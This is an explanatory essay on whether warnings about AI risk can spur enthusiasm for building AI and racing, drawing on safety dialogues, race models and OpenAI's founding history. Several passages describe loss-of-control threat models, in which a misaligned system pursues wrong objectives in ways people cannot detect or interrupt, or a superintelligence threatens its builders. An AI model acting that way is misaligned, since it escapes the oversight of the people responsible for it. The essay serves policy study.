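# How talking about AI risk can increase enthusiasm for building AI and racing to build it

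## The concern and the kinds of meeting it is about

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe also tell their audience that AI will be very powerful, and some listeners respond mainly to the part about power. For example, a government official might attend a briefing on future AI systems that could escape their developers' control or help a terrorist design a pathogen, believe the experts, and leave wanting their own country to have such systems before a rival does. In that case, experts who hoped to make the official more careful may have made them less careful.

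People who work on AI policy usually distinguish what an AI system can do (its capabilities) from how safely it does it. Capabilities enthusiasm is a greater interest in building or deploying more powerful AI, without a matching rise in concern for safety. If it spreads among rival companies or governments, it can add to race dynamics, the pressure to develop AI faster and less carefully because others might get there first. Many people want to race for reasons unrelated to warnings about AI risk. How much the warnings add to that desire is an open question, and there is little direct evidence on it.

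### What the warnings are about

The risks in question are very large ones. In its account of a discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named the spread of weapons of mass destruction, destabilising military and cyber activity, and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system pursues the wrong objectives in ways people find hard to detect or interrupt.

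Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly problems of misuse, in which the AI does what its user asks and the user means harm. Loss of control is closer to an accident. The usual explanation is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system ends up pursuing and the goals its developers wanted it to have. This difference probably affects how people respond to a warning. Someone who hears about misuse can conclude that the right people should have the technology. But a misaligned system could hurt the country that built it along with everyone else, so building it first is less obviously a protection.

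Computer scientists, company executives, diplomats and heads of government now take part in these discussions, and they seldom discuss only the dangers. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure over lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

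### Who is in the room

A safety dialogue is a meeting, usually international, where people discuss the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. Its rules determine who hears warnings about these risks and what they can do about them afterwards.

In official diplomacy, or track one, governments talk to governments. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced that the United States and China had agreed in September 2026 to hold such a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. An official who leaves such a meeting wanting to build faster may be able to act on that the same week.

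Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and officials, with the officials attending in a personal capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says the format is attractive because officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas without fear that their comments will become public. A China-US Track 1.5 dialogue met in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on its agenda. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), attendees included people from Chinese government agencies and think tanks and, from the American side, the Asia Society.

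Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between people from rival countries who speak for themselves, not their governments. Scientists run some of them. Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It was meant partly to build a shared understanding of the risks and partly to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Such dialogues have become fairly common. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel cites a count by the organisation Concordia AI of 12 between China and the West.

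Track two talks are less separate from government than their definition suggests. USIP's experts think these unofficial talks work best when they have some connection to formal policy, and encourage participants to share what they learn with officials. That is the purpose of the talks, but participants can also pass on enthusiasm for building AI.

Multi-stakeholder dialogues bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a long-running track-two dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, contrasts them with "intergovernmental" meetings, to which companies and civil society are generally not invited. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, invited companies, researchers and civil society as well as all 193 member states.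 It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. These rankings suggest that groups hearing the same warning will have quite different priorities, though they don't show that a warning changed anyone's mind.

### The 2023 report

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest statement of the concern for people who organise these meetings. It came out on 31 October 2023, just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Oliver Guest and Michael Aird worked at the institute, and Fynn Heide worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide also helped develop the first International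 Dialogue on AI Safety and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series.

The authors support safety dialogues. They think such meetings could raise concern and understanding among people who matter for AI, and be a step towards deeper cooperation between countries. They write mainly about meetings on catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. These meetings bring together participants from at least US and Chinese institutions, most of whom have a technical background, and include no official government representatives. The authors expect much of their advice to apply to other types of meeting, though less of it to meetings between governments.

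Because so little research on safety dialogues existed, they based their advice on past events, handbooks on track-two diplomacy, and their own reasoning and experience in AI governance. They chose events at which people from different countries had tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology, namely the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics. They acknowledge that their search for these events was not systematic, that the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict, and that they had limited experience of safety dialogues in particular.

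That method supports their advice on how to run a meeting. They describe no comparable search for the harms a meeting might do, and instead "sketch out" the outcomes that worry them most. Capabilities enthusiasm is the first they list. Their brief reasoning is that an argument that AI could cause an extreme catastrophe generally includes the claim that AI could be extremely capable. A listener may absorb the claim about capability but not the one about danger, and then care more about whether their own group has powerful systems than about whether those systems are safe.

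Guest and colleagues give some reasons to expect AI's potential to make a stronger impression than its danger. People already have strong incentives to deploy useful AI. Its uses can be easier to grasp than its risks, which may sound speculative. Participants who build AI for a living may also dwell on its potential. Guest and colleagues do not advise against meeting, but they argue that organisers should ask whether the likely benefits outweigh the harm, since some risk of harm will nearly always remain.

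Their evidence that the effect happens is in a footnote. They write that they and various people they know in policy and AI research have repeatedly seen others react to information about large-scale AI risks by becoming more interested in AI's potency and in having their own groups develop or deploy it faster.

This evidence is anecdotal, as the authors acknowledge. They give no names, dates or numbers. They don't say how many listeners became more cautious or were indifferent, and surprising reactions are easier to remember than dull ones. They also don't say that the reactions happened at safety dialogues, so they could have happened in private conversations. The authors write that people reacted this way "partly" and "at least temporarily". The same listeners may also have become more worried about safety, and their excitement may soon have worn off.

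Still, the footnote deserves some weight, because the people reporting the effect wanted to spread concern about AI risk, and it is awkward for them if doing so backfires. Their testimony is a good reason to look for the effect, but it can't be used to estimate how common the effect is.

### Enthusiasm, rivalry and leaks

Discussions of how safety talk can backfire tend to combine different effects. Guest and colleagues, for example, put greater interest in capabilities and a more competitive view of rivals under one heading. The two often occur together, as in the official from the opening example, but either can occur alone. A company founder may hear that AI will soon outperform most experts and decide to build more of it, without thinking about competitors. An official may come to see another country's AI programme as a threat and respond with export controls or espionage, without wanting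 their own country to build anything faster.

Meetings can spread technical knowledge about how to build more powerful AI, even if they change no one's attitudes. This is called capabilities diffusion. It is a particular hazard for safety meetings because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. This makes the system easier to steer, and therefore a better product or weapon.

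Guest and colleagues see three ways diffusion could do damage. Institutions might keep their staff away from dialogues for fear of it, frontier progress might speed up and leave less time for safety work, and more groups might become able to build dangerous systems. But they think people should not overstate the problem, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and one who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too.

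Guest and Williams distinguish the leaking of methods from capabilities disclosure, which is the spread of information about how advanced a country's or company's AI is. A warning can disclose capabilities even when the speaker reveals no technical detail. If participants from one country keep bringing up AI-enabled cyberattacks, the others may infer, rightly or wrongly, that those participants have seen their own systems get better at hacking. Some people see this as a benefit of the talks. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

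Guest and Williams consider it unclear whether disclosure makes rivals race harder. They cite two mathematical models with conflicting results. In the older one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In the newer one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, it does so only when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to who gets the technology first. Guest and Williams add that such models rest on strong assumptions, such as that each developer behaves like a single, coherent actor that maximises its expected gains.

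Distinguishing these effects helps in choosing precautions. A rule against sharing technical details might prevent a leak, but it would not have affected the official at the briefing, who learned nothing technical.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that talk of AI risk increased enthusiasm for building AI requires evidence that someone's beliefs or behavior changed, that the discussion caused the change, and that the change would not have happened anyway.

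It can be hard to establish even that someone's enthusiasm for AI changed, because few people record it before a meeting. Capabilities enthusiasm also means interest that outruns concern, so both have to be measured. A minister who leaves a briefing wanting a national AI programme and a strict safety regulator has become more interested in AI, but doesn't clearly fit the definition.

Cause is harder still to establish, since most people who attend meetings about AI are already interested in it. They also read the same news as everyone else, and a new model may come out in the week of the meeting. Remarks that mention both danger and competition are especially easy to over-read. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi on an alert system for AI incidents, but was unenthusiastic about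 any further guardrails because he thought they might endanger the United States' lead. His remarks do not show that talking about risk sharpened his wish to lead, because the administration was already talking about its lead in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) quotes at second hand, said then that the United States was able to discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead".

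People skip the last requirement most often. Guest and colleagues apply it to diffusion when they point out that a researcher could have published the insight anyway. It applies to enthusiasm too. An official who learns at a dialogue that AI will be powerful might have learned it from a newspaper a month later, in which case the dialogue did little more than inform the official sooner. This probably matters more now than it did in 2023, because most listeners now learn less about AI's power from a warning.

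An experiment can meet all these requirements if researchers randomly choose who receives a warning, though it may only capture what people think for the next ten minutes. A letter or memo in which a decision-maker gives the warning as the reason for a project can also be strong evidence, unless the project was already under way. Evidence is hardest to find in private dialogues, because participants often agree not to reveal who said what. Edelman lists governments' "total deniability" about the results as one of the strengths of track two.

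The same test applies to claims that a warning made people more careful. A regulator who tightens a rule the week after a safety briefing may have had the draft ready for months.

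## Why a warning about AI can make people want to build it

A warning about AI can make a listener want to build it, because they may infer that anything so dangerous must be powerful, notice a technology they had been ignoring, learn that a competitor is ahead, or start to worry about what a rival country will do. Researchers have turned some of these ideas into mathematical models. These can show what someone would have to believe for racing to look sensible, but not how often warnings backfire.

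### Inferring power from danger

Warnings of an AI catastrophe usually imply that AI will be powerful, as Guest and colleagues pointed out. Whether listeners then want to build it depends on how much of the danger they also take in.

A small illustration with invented numbers makes this clearer. Let p be the chance that AI turns out to be powerful, and r the chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe. V is the gain from being first, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. If weak AI is worth nothing either way, the value of racing is:

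p[(1 − r)V − rL]

Suppose the listener values powerful AI at 100 if it goes well and at −500 if it causes a catastrophe. Before the warning, they think AI has a 10% chance of being powerful and, if it is, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.1 × (95 − 25), or 7. The warning persuades them that AI is much more likely to be powerful, and they raise that chance to 50%. If their estimate of the risk of catastrophe stays at 5%, the value of racing rises to 35. If they also accept that the risk is 30%, the value falls to −40.

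With these numbers, racing has a positive value as long as r is below one in six, whatever p is. But if racing has a cost, p affects whether it is worth that cost. If an AI programme costs 10, the listener would have stayed out before the warning, when racing was worth 7, but would join in after it, when racing is worth 35.

Partly persuading someone can also be worse than not persuading them at all. Suppose a warning leads the listener to raise r from 0.05 to 0.12, which is a fairly serious response. Racing is then worth 14 to them, twice as much as before the warning.

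The result depends on V staying the same, and some kinds of danger should lower it. A commenter on *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, distinguishes the power to do good, the power to deter harm and the power to do indiscriminate harm. Nuclear weapons can deter other countries from using theirs. An engineered pandemic virus neither does good nor deters harm, so a sensible government has little reason to want one. The commenter suggests persuading policymakers that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is more like the virus. This argument might work for superintelligence, but it is harder to make about AI in general, which people already use and pay for.

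### Attention hazards

A warning can also affect someone who learns no new facts from it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public.

He argues that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and must search for the most promising ones. If defence planners spend their time discussing viral attacks, they hint to an adversary that viral weapons deserve a closer look. The better the planners are at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful the hint.

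Ministers have to choose which technologies get their time and money, so a run of alarming briefings about AI could move it up their list, even though they are not usually looking for ways to do harm. The argument is much weaker for a minister who already puts AI first.

Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, where a vivid account provokes a reaction that a dry account of the same facts would not. For example, a story about a machine outwitting an army might excite some listeners who would be unmoved by a table of risk estimates.

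Silence is not necessarily safer. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks studying existential risks might do more harm than good, though he likes to believe that it reduces them on balance. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are.

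### Learning that a competitor is ahead

A warning from an AI company may also contain news about that company. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

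Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from this episode and builds a model with two labs. The first has evidence that its AI can do something dangerous and decides whether to publish that evidence as a warning. The second sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning proves that the danger is real but contains no technical instructions or performance figures.

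When one laboratory warns that it has found proof of danger, the danger itself gives a second laboratory less reason to hurry, since it would also suffer in an accident. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such proof, so the warning is also evidence that the first laboratory has made progress. If the lead is still worth contesting, that progress makes catching up more valuable. The second laboratory speeds up when it is confident enough that the first is advanced.

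Advanced laboratories lose the most when a competitor chases them, so they keep quiet more often than other laboratories do. The competitor knows this and gives less weight to the warnings it sees. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that the remaining warnings would come mostly from laboratories not worth chasing. So in much of the model, the competitor speeds up after only some warnings.

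As an example with invented numbers, suppose the competitor speeds up only if it is at least 50% sure that the other laboratory is advanced, and that 60% of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 points and a less advanced one loses 2. Either kind gains 4 points from publishing, minus a random amount between 0 and 20. Ding's equations then imply that advanced laboratories publish 10% of their dangerous findings, less advanced ones publish 15%, and the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings.

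Suppose a government subsidy raises the value of publishing from 4 points to 6. The two publication rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, and the competitor speeds up after 75% of warnings. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at half. Someone who studied only the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, but would miss the extra racing.

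That exact balance holds only if the competitor has one fixed threshold. With many competitors whose costs differ, Ding finds that the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn rises a little, though warnings and racing still increase together. The whole effect also depends on the second laboratory having a chance to catch up. If the first were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the second.

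Ding's model also gives a reason to welcome warnings. If a laboratory's only reward for publishing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster competitor. Its voluntary warnings therefore lower the expected risk of an accident, even though some prompt a competitor to speed up. But if publishing brings other rewards, as it would if warnings work as marketing, a laboratory might publish one that makes an accident more likely.

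Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published summaries of the model's test results, so competitors did not need to infer its progress from the warning alone. In the paper's clearer example, which involves no warning, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that AI companies react to news of progress, and warnings are only one source of such news.

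### The security dilemma

A country may race even if its leaders would prefer that nobody built the technology. International relations scholars call this sort of problem a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all end up less secure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI could produce an intense version of it. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all its rivals. That possibility alone might frighten the others. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side has to guess how advanced the other's AI is.

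The earlier illustration left this out, because it assumed that staying out of the race was worth zero. The listener who puts p at 0.5 and r at 0.3 values racing at −40. Suppose they are sure that a rival will build the same AI if they don't, with the same chance of catastrophe, and that a rival's success would be worth −50 to them. Staying out is then worth 0.5 × (0.7 × −50 − 0.3 × 500), or −92.5, so they prefer racing even though they expect it to go badly.

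Telling this listener that AI is even more dangerous will not dissuade them from racing. They expect the same risk of catastrophe whether they race or not, so a higher r makes both choices worse and racing is still the better one. They might change their mind if they thought the rival would hold back, or that racing made a catastrophe more likely. For example, if racing raised r from 0.3 to 0.5, racing would be worth −100 and staying out would be slightly better.

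Rendall and colleagues argue that racing raises the risk because it leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, takes money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. But they also report that some people cite the danger of misaligned AI as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because it could then use some of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead.

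In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar camp among people who work on AI safety. Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it first. They recognise the danger as well as the power, but lean towards racing because they believe someone else will build it anyway.

China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public words or behaviour to suggest that it is, but think it might feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold. They also point out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A warning that convinces these policymakers could make them take the danger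 seriously, but could also make such a war more likely.

How strongly the dilemma pushes countries to race depends partly on how hostile they are to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In its model, if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the country that is behind is not very capable, that country does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up.

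### A few eager listeners

A warning about AI could make nearly everyone more cautious and still start a race to build it. Leake stresses that she is not sure, but she thinks the harm done when people, organisations or states decide to build AI because it is powerful outweighs the benefit of scaring others. One sufficiently strong builder could be enough to kill everyone, and those who are cautious would struggle to stop every builder.

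A simple calculation shows why people worry that a warning about AI could prompt someone to build it. Suppose 20 capable organisations hear a warning, and each independently has a 5% chance of responding with a serious project of its own. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even though on average 19 of the 20 would respond as the speaker hoped. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" makes the related point that when several actors could each go ahead alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all of them.

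This argument assumes that the eager listeners have the means to act. If only 2 of the 20 have enough money, chips and staff, the chance falls to about 10%. It also assumes that the cautious majority can't stop them. A cautious founder probably can't, but a cautious government can refuse permits or restrict the sale of chips. A warning that mainly reaches people with such powers should therefore do more good relative to harm than one that mainly reaches people who could start companies.

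The founder of PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied in a comment on Leake's post that the idea of powerful AI was already mainstream. ChatGPT had grown faster than any other app, its maker openly wanted to build AGI, and investors had put billions into the field. He accepted that it would probably have been good to keep the idea from spreading. Since that was no longer possible, he thought campaigners should spread ideas that people had not yet absorbed, such as that a pause is possible.

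One commenter in the thread answered that attention is a matter of degree and that governments could still give AI less of it. Another doubted that government interest much affected the pace of frontier AI development, since governments had not tried to train leading models themselves. A third thought that warnings had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had done more harm than good. The founder's reply seems stronger now than when he wrote it, though it applies mainly to the idea that AI is powerful. Someone who already knows that may still learn from a warning that a particular rival is close.

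### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the race itself. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

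Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. But the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety, and this limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = D/e, so the leader can be as safe as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The probability of disaster is 1 minus that safety level.

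Suppose the leader and the runner-up hold a safety dialogue. It builds some trust, so enmity falls. But it also gets publicity, and a third team enters the race and turns out to be close behind the leader. The numbers are invented, and the risks are calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

| Situation | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dialogue | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
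| The dialogue lowers enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| It also attracts a close rival | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

The new rival cancels most of the benefit, though the risk is still slightly lower than before the dialogue. If the newcomer were less than 0.08 behind the leader, the dialogue would have increased the risk. The table also assumes that the newcomer shares the lower enmity, because the model gives every team the same enmity toward every other team. If the newcomer missed the talks and kept its enmity at 1, the risk would rise to 90%.

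In this model, more competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With enmity at 1, public capabilities, and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and differences in capability matter a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

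A warning can also change enmity (e), which in this model is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose both teams value their own success at 100 and value a rival's success and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 1. If a warning persuades them that a disaster would be −300, the loss from a rival's success is still 100, but the loss from a disaster rises to 400. Enmity falls to 0.25, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. A warning that mainly persuades them that the winner will dominate the loser raises enmity. Armstrong and colleagues only consider enmity up to 1, but they acknowledge that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

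These results depend on severe simplifications. The model assumes that every team has to race, so nobody can hear a warning and decide not to build. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that teams know exactly how much risk they take when they cut corners. The model is therefore more useful for studying what happens after a warning has attracted a new competitor than for predicting whether it will attract one.

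### Whether it helps to know how close the others are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase risk in their model, whether it is about a team's own capability or its rivals'. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, there is no risk if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose total safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

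A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable they both are. Knowing only one's own capability can still be more dangerous than public knowledge when enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, the risk is 82% if each team knows only its own capability and 73% if capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 60%, when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

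Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more favourable conclusion about disclosure. They model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. As in the older model, a state can give up some safety for better performance. But a small lead in performance may only improve a state's chance of winning, rather than settle the race. They call the size of this effect the decisiveness of the race.

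In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, disclosure has two opposing effects. They expect states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but states that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. The second effect is stronger when a race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Their pessimistic result depends heavily on this assumption.

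The effect of revealing capabilities in a dialogue depends on facts that its planners may not know beforehand. If the participants discover a large gap between them, the one behind may relax or give up. But they have a reason to hurry if the gap is small and they think the first to build the technology takes everything. A warning that stresses decisive strategic advantage could push them to hurry by making them believe this.

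### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that believing AI will be decisive should also give a country reasons not to race. Its argument starts from two assumptions in the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

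If both are true, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to hide the project, though Katzke and Futerman think a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

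The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every other country's army could also threaten the country that built it. To give one state a decisive advantage, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, before others could catch up or intervene, and this would leave developers little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that even if they did control it, a handful of people would then hold overwhelming power inside their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

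They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

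The low threshold depends on the payoffs, and a warning can change them. Suppose a listener believes in the power of AI but not in the three dangers, and concludes that racing alone would be worth 12 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race even though both would prefer that neither did. The listener would hold back again if they took the dangers seriously enough to value racing alone at less than 10, provided they trusted the rival.

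Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a frightened state still builds superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival will take the 10% risk. To change that decision, someone would have to persuade it that its chance of losing control was above 20%, or lower the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. A warning can do the first, but the second requires an agreement that each side can check.

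They are optimistic about such checks because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could see, but they acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make checking harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

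The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive about leaders who accept both of its assumptions, but it doesn't cover people who want AI for other reasons. A company founder may care more about profit than national survival, and many American politicians want a general technological lead over China without aiming for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman treat such a lead as a separate goal, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. An official who leaves a briefing wanting more data centres for economic growth could therefore accept their whole argument and still want them built.

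## Case histories from AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders or early backers who thought AI might cause a catastrophe. Some of them explained why they built AI anyway, in private letters, in court or in public.

These companies' histories can support three readings. Talk of AI risk may have led the founders to start a company that nobody would have started otherwise. It may have shaped a company they would have started anyway, for example by persuading them to set it up as a non-profit. Or the founders may have wanted money, power or scientific glory, and used the language of safety to justify starting the company.

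Dates help to tell these apart, since a plan made before the warning can't have come from it. Private messages are usually better evidence than speeches, although they can also be sales pitches. It also helps to check whether founders kept to their safety arguments once these became inconvenient. But the sample is biased because it leaves out people who heard the same warnings and decided not to build AI.

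### How OpenAI began

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Musk and Altman had both been reading about AI risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control, and that whoever built the first one might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it.

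In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico. It brought leading AI researchers together with Musk, Bostrom and others who worried about AI's long-term dangers. Many attendees signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Within about two weeks Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and in July it announced grants to 37 projects.

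Musk's first large response to these discussions was to pay other people to make AI safer. He co-founded an AI laboratory eleven months after the conference, but many other things could have influenced him in that time.

The best evidence that fear of AI led to OpenAI is an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. Altman wrote that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology for the world and that the staff be paid like start-up employees if it worked, and said they would support all regulation. Musk replied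 two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman wrote this in private, almost nine years before Musk sued, and he gave the danger as a reason for the project. His reasoning also depended on believing that nobody could stop AI and that Google was the wrong company to build it. But he was asking a rich man for help, and Musk's fears were already public, so an email about the threat from Google was a good way to interest Musk, whatever Altman's own reasons were.

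Other exhibits show that on 24 June Altman proposed that the laboratory should create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, when he could release it as someone building AI himself. Musk agreed to everything. Altman may have thought the letter would carry more weight that way, but the delay meant starting to build AI before pushing to restrain it.

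### The fear of Google and DeepMind

Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk said he had worried Page was not taking the risks of AI seriously.

The quarrel probably happened. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times feature reprinted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), places it at Musk's 2015 birthday party and draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two of the party's guests. Tegmark described a similar argument between the two men in his book *Life 3.0*.

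The party's date, the summer of 2015, is a problem for Musk's story because Altman had already proposed the laboratory by then. If the quarrel happened there, it may have strengthened Musk's commitment but can't have given Altman the idea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the argument to 2013, which would mean that Musk waited two years to act on it. Musk has also given the quarrel a smaller role in his break with Page, saying in a 2025 deposition that the friendship ended when OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google (quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*).

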